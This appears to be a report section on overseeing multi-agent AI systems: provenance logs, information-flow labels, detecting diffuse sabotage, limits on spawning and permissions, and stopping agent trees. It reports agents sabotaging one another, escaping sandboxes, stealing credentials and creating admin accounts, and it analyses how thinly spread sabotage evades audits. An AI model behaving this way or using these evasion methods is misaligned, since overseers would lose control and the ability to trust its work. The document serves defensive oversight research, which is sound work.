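The most hostile behaviour came from agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and sometimes disguised their own code as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus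 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

A truce between agents is not always what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up the job their users had assigned. Anthropic deliberately set up this conflict, and it expects agents with more varied backgrounds to behave less alike than those in its experiments. The results are a warning about what can happen, but they don't measure how often it will.

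### Recording where information came from

Tracing influence starts with a provenance record, which lists who produced an item, when, and from what inputs. In the tax example, the checkout page's record would list the invoice program and the notes file. The invoice program's record would list the first agent's note, and that note's record would list the sample file of trade prices. The engineer could follow the error back through these records in a few minutes without reading three full transcripts.

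The software that runs the agents should write these records and has to identify each instance separately. OpenAI's agents shared a login for the package repository, and the login did not identify which agent had written what. OpenAI removed it from new research runs in early July.

A familiar name does not prove where an item came from either. On July 9, an agent began trying to make the repository store its material under the name of a trusted item. It succeeded, and any agent that later requested the trusted item could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A provenance record can guard against this by including a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from an item's contents, which changes when the contents change even if the name stays the same.

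Hashes can also protect the log itself if each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Haber and Stornetta described the basic method in 1991 as a way to prove when someone had created a document. If an agent alters entry 50, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, and correcting entry 51 breaks the match with entry 52. An agent that controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the overseer regularly copies the latest hash to a system that no agent can reach. If an agent then alters an entry made before that copy, the recalculated hash won't match the copied one.

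This reveals changes to old entries but doesn't ensure that new entries are true. If an agent can feed false information to the software that writes the log, the log will preserve it. The log also misses anything that passes through a system nobody thought to record, such as the package repository before July.

Even a perfect provenance record shows only what an agent read, not what influenced it. If the third agent in the tax example had read 50 notes, the record would list all 50. The engineer could find the important one by rerunning the agent without each note in turn. A language model's output varies from run to run, so testing each note might take ten runs, and explaining one action might take 500. The method can also fail when two notes have the same effect. If "prices exclude tax" would have been enough on its own to make the third agent add tax, removing either that note or the line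 about the invoice program would leave the error in place, so neither would appear to be the cause.

### Following a label through a shared file

Provenance records help after something has gone wrong, but information-flow labels can prevent it. A label attached to data carries over to everything that agents make from that data. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out the theory.

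In Denning's model, every item belongs to a security class. The symbol ⊕ combines two classes, and an arrow means that information may flow from one class to another. If an agent combines information from classes A and B and writes the result to a place of class C, the system permits this only if

A ⊕ B → C.

A class can be as simple as a set of labels. Combining two classes then means taking all the labels from both, and information may flow only to places that accept every label it carries. Suppose the shop labels anything derived from customer records "customer" and anything derived from public web pages "web", and outgoing email accepts "web" but not "customer".

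| Step | Labels on the result |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 summarises complaints from the customer database in the shared notes | customer |
| Agent 2 reads the notes and a web page about delivery times, then drafts a leaflet | customer, web |
| Agent 3 tries to email the leaflet to a printing company | The system blocks the email |

Agent 3 never opened the customer database, and a reviewer could not tell from its transcript that the leaflet drew on that database. The label carries that information through the shared file. The same rule would stop the two workers in the earlier example from leaking customer records together.

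Labels can also mark what an overseer should distrust. The shop could refuse to release any software with a "web" label until a person approves it, in case a web page contained a planted instruction.

Denning's model also covers information that an agent reveals without copying anything. If agent 1 writes "call back" beside an order only when the customer owes money, a reader can infer the debt from the note. The note therefore needs the "customer" label even though it contains no customer data.

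### When everything carries a label

If the leaflet says only that most complaints concern late deliveries, blocking it is a false alarm. The system cannot detect this, because an agent's output might depend on anything in its context. The safe rule is to give the output every label attached to anything the agent has read. Labels therefore accumulate and rarely disappear, which security researchers call label creep.

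In the illustrative company of 111 agents, suppose one agent reads a web page and writes to a notes file that everyone uses. If the system labels whole files, all 111 agents carry the "web" label once they have read the notes. Separate files only slow the spread. If each agent instead reads the latest work of two others, picked at random, every hour, the expected number of agents with the label goes from 1 to about 3, then 9, 24, 58 and 99. After six hours, practically all of them have it.

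Once every agent carries the label, it is almost useless for choosing which actions to audit. Suppose the web page was malicious and caused 30 harmful actions, all by three agents that together take about 270 actions a day. If only those three carry the label, 200 audits of labelled actions would include about 22 of the harmful ones. If every agent carries it, 200 audits would include fewer than one on average.

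Labelling each line of the notes instead of the whole file helps if agents read only the lines they need. The overseer can also let a trusted check remove a label, for instance after it confirms that the leaflet contains no personal details. But the check can make mistakes, and it becomes an obvious target for a hostile agent.

Another option is to restrict what a message can contain. If a testing agent can report only "pass" or "fail", its report cannot carry a planted instruction. Some information can still get through, since a thousand such reports could encode about 125 characters of text. The restriction also suits only jobs with simple answers, because an agent that has to explain why a test failed needs to write sentences.

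### Should agents be able to communicate at all?

Cutting every connection between agents would avoid most of these problems but lose the benefits of teamwork. OpenAI holds that communication between agents can create risk but is not a problem in itself. The company wants its models to divide up work and finish it faster, which requires them to exchange information.

Anthropic's search for software flaws provides some support for this. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. When Anthropic counted only the parts of the code that both groups had been told to search, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, but the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws. The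 agents on the forum built tools, specialised and chose where to look, so they found flaws that the independent agents did not.

Complete isolation is also difficult to achieve. Wijk and colleagues note that the package repository in the July attack was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that agents in an OpenAI test passed information through shared hardware, even though they had no network connection or shared files. OpenAI then changed its monitoring to detect this.

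Closing channels might also make the remaining communication harder to read. Expertium, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that if developers keep shutting down message boards where agents write in plain language, agents may eventually learn to hide messages inside ordinary text. Expertium concedes that people closing a channel now and then would put little pressure on agents to do this, but says automated monitors that interrupt many attempts during training would put more. The argument is speculative, but it is a reason to value channels that an overseer can read.

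OpenAI has recently moved towards providing such a channel inside a closed environment. After another agent reached the internet in September, the company decided to train its new models offline. According to TecnoAndroid, Anthropic had already done the same. OpenAI's agents now use an imitation of the internet with its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board, where they can work together without reaching outside systems. The drawback is that browsing the real web helps agents become more capable. OpenAI also plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

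Messages on an approved message board can still be unsafe, but the developer can record every message, identify its author and attach labels from the start, which nobody could do reliably on a German wiki.

The harm from isolating agents depends mainly on whether they need each other's information. The agents in the July test and on the wikis each had their own task, so separating them would not have prevented anything their developer wanted. But the agents rebuilding the shop's website need to know what the others have done. A sensible default is to separate agents whose tasks are unrelated, and to give agents on the same job one shared channel that the overseer can read and in which the agents cannot edit earlier entries.

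## Can sabotage be spread so thinly that no single action reveals it?

Even if an overseer can read every message between agents, the messages and actions may all look ordinary. Diffuse sabotage is harm that comes from many small acts, none of which looks serious alone. Agents can divide one harmful task into small steps, or they can do their assigned work slightly worse in many places. These two forms call for different checks.

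In a divided harm, a saboteur splits one serious act into steps. Suppose three subagents work on the shop's new login codes. One makes each code valid for an hour because customers complained that codes expired too soon. Another shortens the codes to four digits to make them easier to type. A third removes the limit on wrong guesses because it kept locking out honest customers. Each change has a plausible reason, but together they let a thief try all 10,000 possible codes before one expires.

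Agents can also degrade their work by doing many jobs slightly worse than they could, so the harm doesn't depend on a final step. For example, agents that write tests for the shop's software might leave out one useful check in twenty. A reviewer who noticed a missing check would probably take it for an oversight, but over a year more faults would reach customers.

An overseer who finds one step of a divided harm can sometimes stop all of it. For example, the shorter codes do much less damage if the shop keeps its limit on wrong guesses. When the sabotage consists of degraded work, restoring one missing check leaves the others missing unless the overseer realises that there are more.

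### When does spreading help the saboteur?

In the baseline model, k independent harmful acts all get past the audits with probability (1 − fd)^k, where f is the audit rate and d the recognition rate. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − fd)^k.

The table uses the illustrative company's audit rate of 2%.

| Harmful acts | Recognition rate for each act | Chance of catching at least one |
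|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Replacing one plain act of sabotage with 100 equally plain acts makes discovery far more likely. Even if each of the 100 acts is ten times harder to recognise than the single act, the chance of discovery rises from 2% to 18%. It falls back to about 2% if each act is 100 times harder to recognise, so spreading the sabotage helps the saboteur only if the acts are even harder to recognise than that.

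When fd is small, the chance of catching at least one of k acts is close to k × f × d. Spreading the harm over k acts gives k chances to catch it instead of one, so it helps the saboteur only if the recognition rate falls faster than 1/k.

The rule assumes that a reviewer judges each act alone. When a harm is divided into steps, a reviewer may recognise nothing until they see several steps together. Suppose there are ten steps and any two are enough to reveal the plan. If an overseer audits 2% of actions at random, the chance of sampling at least two of the steps is 1.6%. If the reviewer needs three, the chance is less than 0.1%. Dividing a harm into only ten steps can therefore help conceal it, although an overseer who audits related actions together would have a better chance of detecting it.

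### How well do auditors recognise small flaws?

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert human researcher play a hostile AI. The researcher did ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions intended to reverse or distort the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors, who could use AI assistants and rerun the experiments, spent 90 minutes on each version they received. They had to judge whether it contained sabotage and explain how the sabotage worked.

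The sabotaged versions contained 33 deliberate flaws. Seventeen were major, meaning the main conclusion stayed badly distorted unless someone corrected them. The other 16 were minor, such as training a model on half as much data as in the honest version. Auditors could miss a minor flaw and still recover the right conclusion.

On average, auditors fully identified a major flaw 21% of the time and a minor one 13% of the time. At those rates, they would have a 25% chance of fully identifying at least one of two independent minor flaws, so a saboteur who replaced one major flaw with several minor ones would be more likely to be caught. This is only weak evidence against diffuse sabotage, because nobody designed the minor flaws to have a combined effect. A saboteur planning such an effect might choose much smaller flaws.

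The auditors also missed the same flaws as one another. In one experiment, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none of the five identified either of the other two. Finding one piece of sabotage did not lead those four auditors to the rest.

The auditors also could not reliably tell which experiments to distrust. Shenoy and colleagues compared random audits of sabotaged versions with random audits of honest ones. The sabotaged version had the higher suspicion score only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Half of the versions in the study were sabotaged. If only 1% were, about 60 of every 61 experiments the auditors flagged would be honest.

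Having more people audit the same experiment helped. With half credit for partial answers, the average identification score was 22% for one auditor, 34% when counting the better answer from two, and 47% when counting the best answer from all three to six who audited an experiment. But achieving these gains would require someone to pick the correct explanations out of a list that also contains wrong ones. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of flaws, though the comparison with people is uncertain because there were only ten experiments.

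### Material unaccounted for

An overseer who cannot recognise small acts individually can still look for their combined effect. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough that a country might be able to make a bomb. Removing that much at once is called abrupt diversion, and removing it in small amounts over an accounting period is called protracted diversion.

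To detect either, inspectors compare what a plant should have with what it does have:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If it finds 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

In a plant that handles only sealed, countable items, the difference should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. A plant that handles powders or liquids nearly always has a difference because measurements are imprecise. The IAEA lists hiding diverted material in this difference as a concealment method. An AI agent can hide deliberately degraded work among ordinary mistakes in much the same way.

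The alarm threshold therefore depends on measurement error. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, show that a plant that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm should raise an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.65 standard deviations. It then has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3 standard deviations. Detecting a loss of 8 kg this reliably requires a standard deviation of no more than about 2.4 kg, which plants that process large amounts of material typically cannot achieve over a year. With a standard deviation of 8 kg, the chance of detecting the same loss would be 26%.

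### Slow losses and sudden ones

How often to test depends on how the material disappears. Suppose a plant tests once a year with a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg over that year, and its measurement errors are independent from month to month. If it instead tests each month separately, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, its chance of detecting a steady loss totalling 8 kg falls to about 44%. But monthly tests would almost certainly detect a sudden loss of 8 kg within weeks, while a yearly test might come months too late.

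A thief who knows when the accounting year ends can also take half the material before that date and half after it. The chance of an alarm is then 50% in each year, or 75% over both, instead of the 95% chance if the thief took it all in one year.

A cumulative-sum test avoids fixed periods by carrying small losses forward. Let x be the latest difference, measured in standard deviations. The inspector updates a running score S by the rule

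new S = max(0, old S + x − a),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance a makes the score drift back to zero when nothing is missing. If material disappears steadily, x exceeds a on average and the score climbs.

For example, suppose a plant loses one standard deviation of material each month. With a at 0.5 and h at 4, the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm after about 8 months on average. Testing each month separately, with a threshold that makes false alarms equally rare, takes about 25 months. But the single-month test is better at detecting a one-time loss of four standard deviations, which it catches immediately 89% of the time, compared with 31% for the cumulative-sum test starting from zero.

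Burr and colleagues therefore suggest running two cumulative-sum tests together. A test with a small allowance and a high threshold is better at detecting slow losses, while one with a large allowance and a low threshold is better at detecting sudden ones. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) applies a joint test of this type to detect protracted diversion. An overseer of AI agents could run the same tests on any regular count, such as the number of faults customers report each week.

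### How a total weakens as the loss spreads

Totals have limits too. Suppose a saboteur spreads a total loss L over n records, each of which varies by chance with standard deviation s. If these variations are independent, their variances add up to ns², so the total has a standard deviation of s√n. The strength of the test, meaning the size of the loss relative to the noise, is

L / (s√n).

The next table gives the result for L = 8 and s = 1, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

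| Records | Strength of the test | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 99% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20% |

Testing each of the 100 records separately would be even worse. With the same overall chance of a false alarm, it would detect the loss less than 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm.

This favours a saboteur who needs to do a fixed amount of damage and has many records to hide it in, but not one who degrades every record. If each record loses a fixed amount δ, the total loss is nδ and the strength becomes δ√n/s, which increases with the number of records. A loss of 0.08 per record has a strength of 0.8 over 100 records but 3.3 over 1,700, which is enough for a 95% chance of detection. The illustrative company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, so if they all did slightly worse work and the company could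 measure each result, it would soon notice.

### What would an overseer of agents measure?

That condition is hard to meet, because the quality of an agent's work is much harder to define than a kilogram of plutonium. A company can measure the number of faults customers report, the time a program takes to run or the share of tests it passes, but it has no similar measure of whether an agent chose the second-best research plan.

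Some things in an agent hierarchy can be counted, like sealed items in a nuclear plant. The number of administrator accounts, for example, should equal the starting number plus approved additions minus removals. Provided the agents couldn't alter the list, a regular count could have revealed the 22 accounts that OpenAI's responders removed after the July attack, without anyone reading a transcript. Overseers can keep similar tallies of computing time, passwords and software releases.

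The overseer also needs to know what the total would be without sabotage. Suppose the assumed baseline is wrong by a typical amount b per record, always in the same direction. More records do not average this error out, and the strength of the test becomes

δ√n / √(s² + nb²).

This cannot exceed δ/b, however large n gets. If b is also 0.08, the strength over 10,000 records is about 1 instead of 8. A baseline error of this size is plausible for AI agents, since tasks and models change every few months. A policy's own past work doesn't provide a reliable baseline either if the policy has always held back. The overseer could instead estimate the baseline by giving some of the same tasks to people or to a more trusted model.

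Detecting thinly spread sabotage also requires honest measurements. Nuclear inspectors re-measure a sample of a plant's material because the operator might falsify its records. They check each sampled item against the operator's figure, and also add up the differences to look for a trend. An agent hierarchy needs similar checks because the agents often produce the evidence used to judge their own work. If agents leave out one test in twenty, they will find fewer faults before release and the software will look better. The company would need to run its own tests, which the agents have not seen, on a random sample of the work.

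### Comparing groups of agents

Someone has to decide in advance what to count in a total. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding suspicious behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The tool compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same test or one model on different tasks, and points a reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group.

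The tool splits transcripts into single actions. A language model summarises in about two lines what the agent did in each action and why, leaving out details such as file names. Software then converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to place the actions on a map where similar ones lie close together. For each group, the tool calculates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. A person reads examples from the areas where the difference is large and decides whether anything is wrong.

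Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sets of transcripts with over 63,000 actions in total. In one set, they discovered that agents on a programming test could find the original code in the project's saved history and copy it. After the test's maintainers closed this gap, the scores of five models fell, one of them from 50.0% to 18.8%. The tool also found the cheating that researchers already knew about in the other two sets.

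In all three sets, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach a confirmed case within about four actions on average. A reviewer reading in random order would need about 6, 29 and 91 actions. The tool cut the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23. It also found behaviour that an AI judge had overlooked. Claude Opus 4.6 rated one of these cheating actions as routine until the researchers showed it a report of the problem.

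But these were fairly easy cases for research on diffuse sabotage. The cheating actions made up one or two percent of all actions in two of the sets, and a person could recognise each one after opening it. If a harmful task is split into three steps and a different agent carries out each one, the steps may not form a cluster. Degraded work could be even harder to find, because a summary such as "wrote tests for a function" is the same whether the tests are thorough or slightly careless.

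The comparison also needs a group that behaves differently. If all 111 agents in the illustrative company run on one policy and sabotage their work in the same way, comparing one team with another won't reveal the sabotage. An older model or one from another company would be a better comparison, although many of the differences would then be harmless differences in style. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses its advantage when misbehaviour is equally common in all groups, and that it may miss misbehaviour that appears in only a few transcripts.

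When the tool reveals a new kind of misbehaviour, the overseer can add examples of it to an automated monitor's instructions. In one test, this improved two weaker monitors but made a stronger one worse. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the stronger monitor caught 58% of cheating transcripts, down from 86%, possibly because the examples narrowed what it looked for. An overseer should test whether new examples help before giving them to every monitor.

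### A divided espionage campaign

The best-documented real case of harm split into separate tasks is the espionage campaign that Anderson cites as an example of subagents getting past safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work, in tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

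In this case, people misused Claude. They chose the targets, misled Claude about the purpose of the work and approved the most important steps, so the case is not evidence that an AI system would split up a harmful task on its own initiative.

The campaign does show why harm divided among many actions may not stay hidden. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group was making several requests a second, far more than people could make by hand. Once Anthropic noticed the campaign, it still needed ten days to map its full extent. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring that keeps a record across contexts can catch distributed misuse that is missed when each context is monitored separately, although its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

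### Would the small acts add up?

Small acts of sabotage may achieve very little. Ordinary work contains many flaws, and companies already have tests, reviews and later revisions that remove some of them, whether or not they are deliberate. If these remove half of all small flaws, a saboteur has to introduce twice as many to do the same damage, which also doubles the chances of an audit finding one.

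A harmful plan divided into steps can also fail because every step has to survive routine corrections. If each of ten necessary steps has an independent 90% chance of surviving, the whole plan succeeds only 35% of the time. With twenty steps, it succeeds 12% of the time. Similarly, the spies had to check Claude's results before building on them, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data.

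A saboteur may also not know which way to push a research result without knowing what the honest result would be. Shenoy and colleagues gave their saboteur the honest results in advance, which a real one might not have. They suggest that the difficulty of predicting results could limit targeted sabotage. This would matter less for an agent trying only to slow the research down, since it could waste time and computing power whatever the result was.

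These objections are strongest where someone tests the finished product. They are weaker for work whose quality is hard to judge, including much safety research, because that difficulty both hides the sabotage and prevents routine checks from correcting it.

### Would coordination give the saboteurs away?

Agents that split a harmful task among themselves need to know who is doing what. The messages they send to coordinate could expose them, especially if they write as openly as the agents in the July attack did.

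Copies of one policy may need far fewer messages to coordinate, because they tend to make the same choices independently. They can degrade work without any coordination if every copy has the same tendency to hold back. Even a harm divided into steps may not need a plan. If there are ten steps and each agent picks one at random, ten agents have only about a 0.04% chance of covering them all, but 111 agents have a chance of over 99.9%.

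This calculation favours the saboteurs by assuming that any agent can carry out any step, that the order does not matter and that the pieces fit together without adjustment. These assumptions rarely hold in real projects. In Anthropic's experiments, teams of copies working on the same program often made conflicting changes even when they could talk to each other. An orchestrator could arrange the steps through ordinary-looking briefs, but the overseer could then examine those briefs. Evidence of coordination is therefore more likely to expose a harm divided among agents than it is to expose degraded work.

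### How much direct evidence is there?

There is very little direct evidence of AI systems carrying out diffuse sabotage on their own initiative. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models do not appear to sabotage research by themselves, citing Kirk and colleagues, but that some have shown signs of covert underperformance, citing OpenAI. Underperforming on purpose is the closest known behaviour to sabotage through degraded work, but holding back on one task differs from a coordinated attempt to cause harm across many. The agents in the July attack worked toward a narrow goal and seldom tried to hide from people.

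The lack of known cases is less reassuring because auditors are not good at finding them. In the sabotage experiments, auditors fully identified only about one in six planted flaws, even though they knew that half of the versions contained sabotage. An auditor of ordinary work would have less reason to be suspicious, and nobody could tell them afterwards whether they were right.

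## Which limits on spawning, permissions and running time help?

Auditors miss many planted flaws, so an overseer also needs protections that work when nobody recognises the harm. Limits on how many agents exist, what they may do and how long they run can provide some of this protection.

Without limits, a tree can grow very quickly. Suppose an orchestrator creates five agents, each of them creates five more, and this continues for four levels. The tree then has

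1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

agents. If each agent takes ten minutes to create its five, the tree reaches this size in 40 minutes and has 3,906 agents ten minutes later.

### Limits on depth, number, computing and lifetime

A depth limit is the easiest to enforce. The software gives the orchestrator a count of, say, three, gives each new agent a count one lower than its creator's, and refuses to create subagents for an agent whose count is zero. If each agent creates five others, stopping at three levels below the orchestrator instead of four cuts the tree from 781 agents to 156. Keeping four levels but letting each agent create only four others would still leave 341. But a depth limit doesn't cap the total number of agents, because an orchestrator could create 780 directly. Capping the total requires a single counter for the whole tree.

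Limits on computation work best when an agent has to supply its subagents from its own allowance. If every new agent gets a fresh million tokens, a tree of 781 agents can use 781 million. If each agent's tokens are instead deducted from its creator's allowance, the whole tree can't use more than the orchestrator started with. With 20 million tokens and a minimum of 100,000 per agent, the tree could have at most 200 agents.

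Deadlines have to pass down in the same way. If each agent may run for an hour from its own creation, each can create a replacement in its 59th minute, and the work can continue indefinitely. One deadline for the whole tree prevents this. Agents also need a legitimate way to stop early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the July attack, so an agent should be able to report that its task is impossible without being penalized.

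OpenAI's official collaboration tool lets its models launch "a small number of subagent processes", but the company doesn't give the exact number. Software should enforce such a limit, because an orchestrator's judgement can be poor. Early versions of Anthropic's research system created 50 subagents for simple questions.

Limits on creating agents would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI had started all the agents itself. So an overseer also needs to limit how many instances run at once, whoever starts them. Smaller computing allowances might have helped too, since agents with larger allowances were more likely to use the message board.

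Spawn limits also count only the agents that the official software creates. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, a subagent created in some other way holds no delegated credential, so the limits that such a credential contains do not bind it. But services that require the credential will refuse to deal with the subagent, so the harm it can do depends on what it can reach without one.

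### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent should not be able to give a subagent permissions that it lacks itself. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed system for enforcing rules while agents run, expresses this as an intersection. If A₀ is the set of things the person may do, A₁ the set of things the orchestrator may do, and so on, an agent k levels down may do only

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ,

which contains the actions open to everyone in the chain. Adding an agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add any.

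In the job of adding a second login step to a shop's website, the permissions might shrink like this:

| Who acts | Named in the credential | Permissions | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Engineer | Change any code, read customer records, release software | One day |
| Orchestrator | Engineer, orchestrator | Change the login code, run tests | 4 hours |
| Server-side subagent | Engineer, orchestrator, subagent | Change the server's login code, run tests | 1 hour |

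The credential passes from the engineer to the subagent in four steps:

1. The orchestrator presents its own credential and the engineer's to an authorisation server.
2. The server issues a new credential for this job. It names the engineer as the person responsible and the orchestrator as the one acting, in separate fields.
3. The orchestrator adds restrictions on files, time and task, and passes the result to the subagent.
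4. When the subagent tries to change a file, the shop's system checks the signatures, every restriction and the subagent's identity.

If the subagent tries to read customer records, the system refuses, even though the engineer could have read them.

*AI Identity* (2026) explains that existing login standards can issue the credential with separate fields. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the permissions passed along it. Newer designs build the narrowing into the credential. In one type of credential, called a macaroon, software calculates each new signature from the previous signature and the added restriction. An agent that receives only the latest signature can add restrictions but can't remove any, because it can't calculate the earlier signatures from the latest one.

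These checks need very little computing. *AIP* (2026) presents a protocol in which each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes to the credential. In a trial with several agents, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total response time and rejected all 600 simulated attacks. The protocol's designers ran these tests themselves. No credential can stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general approach as shared by a few early proposals but not yet a consensus.

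*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent below it.

Narrow credentials help little if agents can share broad ones with each other. In July, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the message board, where any other agent could use them. Credentials tied to that agent's identity would not have worked for the others. A developer can also keep credentials away from agents altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a custodian holds the credential, checks that the user approved a particular operation, and carries out only that operation.

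### Confused deputies and looser rules

An agent that can't borrow a credential may still persuade the credential's owner to use it. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem, after an example Norm Hardy published in 1988. In his example, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

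Suppose the shop has a release agent that can publish software, and the server-side subagent asks it to publish an untested change. If the publishing system checks only the release agent's permissions, the request succeeds. Under the intersection rule, the system checks the whole chain and refuses because the subagent isn't allowed to publish. To do this, it must identify both the caller and the party whose authority the call relies on. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) proposes recording the two separately. But the system also refuses legitimate requests from the subagent, so someone with permission to publish has to approve them.

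Besanson describes a similar failure called constraint laundering, in which an agent passes forbidden work to an agent with looser rules. For example, an orchestrator that needs approval to spend more than £50,000 could delegate a larger purchase to a subagent that has no such limit. Besanson proposes that subagents inherit their creator's rules. If a subagent can't apply a rule because it lacks some information, such as how much the other subagents have spent, the check happens at the lowest level that has the information.

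Besanson tested SARC in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times. A system that audited orders only afterwards let through an average of 27 large orders that needed approval. SARC let through none, but so did two simpler systems that checked orders in advance. SARC also referred about 160 cases per 1,000 orders for review, which would quickly use up a small review budget. The simulation assumed that the rules recognised every violation. Its results support checking actions before they happen, but it did not involve delegation between agents, so it provides no evidence on whether inherited rules prevent laundering.

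Inherited rules can still allow harmful combinations of individually permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* notes that standard permission systems do not restrict such combinations or take into account what an agent has already done. Information-flow labels can fill this gap, because an agent's output carries the labels of everything it has read.

### Why a tree is hard to stop

An overseer stops an agent that works alone by ending its run. If the agent is part of a hierarchy, the agents it created may keep running, a successor may pick up its plan, and its files, accounts and scheduled jobs remain.

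OpenAI took ten days to stop all the agents and models it linked to the July attack. Its security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created another administrator account. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by July 20. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work on that family of models, but it later found another version, which it shut down on July 29.

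Permissions can outlast the agents too. On July 9, the package repository issued credentials valid for a year. The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 used leftover key material to make new credentials, so deleting the old accounts would not have kept them out. In such cases, an overseer also has to replace the key.

In a large tree, responders will probably also miss some agents. If they have a 1% chance of missing each of 781 agents, they will miss about eight on average, and the chance of missing none is only 0.04%. Short-lived credentials limit the damage these agents can do. If every credential expires after ten minutes unless the system renews it, a missed agent loses access within ten minutes of the stop.

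### A safe order for stopping

These problems suggest an order for the steps:

1. Block the creation of new agents. Suppose responders stop ten agents a minute while 2% of the remaining agents create another each minute. A tree of 781 gains about 16 agents a minute and keeps growing. If nothing can create new agents, the responders finish in under 80 minutes.
2. Suspend the tree's credentials and outside connections, so that agents still running can do less harm.
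3. Pause all the agents together. Stopping only the orchestrator leaves its workers following old instructions.
4. Copy the transcripts, logs and shared files before changing anything. OpenAI preserved the compromised repository's storage in early July before it rebuilt the system.
5. Remove the accounts, keys, scheduled jobs and notes that the agents left behind.
6. Complete or undo unfinished work, such as a change that has reached only half of a database.
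7. Restart in stages with new credentials, beginning with the least risky work.

Blocking, suspending and pausing should happen within seconds of each other, because an agent whose credential fails may look for another one.

### The cost of stopping too much

Suppose the illustrative company's 111 agents work around the clock, and five false alarms a day each stop work for half an hour. The company loses about 10% of the day's work if every agent stops each time, but only about 1% if just the affected team of 11 stops.

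A partial stop is harder when teams share agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that can cancel one link in a network of delegations. If two team leads use the same testing agent, cancelling one lead's link leaves the tester working for the other. This keeps useful work going, but it is unsafe if the tester has already received bad instructions from the suspended lead.

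OpenAI accepted much larger interruptions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer than two weeks, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs and delays give staff a reason to let a doubtful run continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of June 27.

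### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Anthropic also had incidents in the summer of 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's response as of August 31. The table compares Anthropic's measures with OpenAI's, including what OpenAI reported in October.

| Measure | Status | Evidence from tests |
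|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: remove the agents' shared repository login | Done in early July | Agents were exchanging messages again by July 8 |
| OpenAI: isolate training from the internet | Done before training resumed on October 1 | OpenAI's own agents found ways out, which it says it fixed |
| OpenAI: monitor all work that involves tools | Expanded, with full coverage as the goal | Outside reviewers found a way to hide actions, and have not verified the fix |
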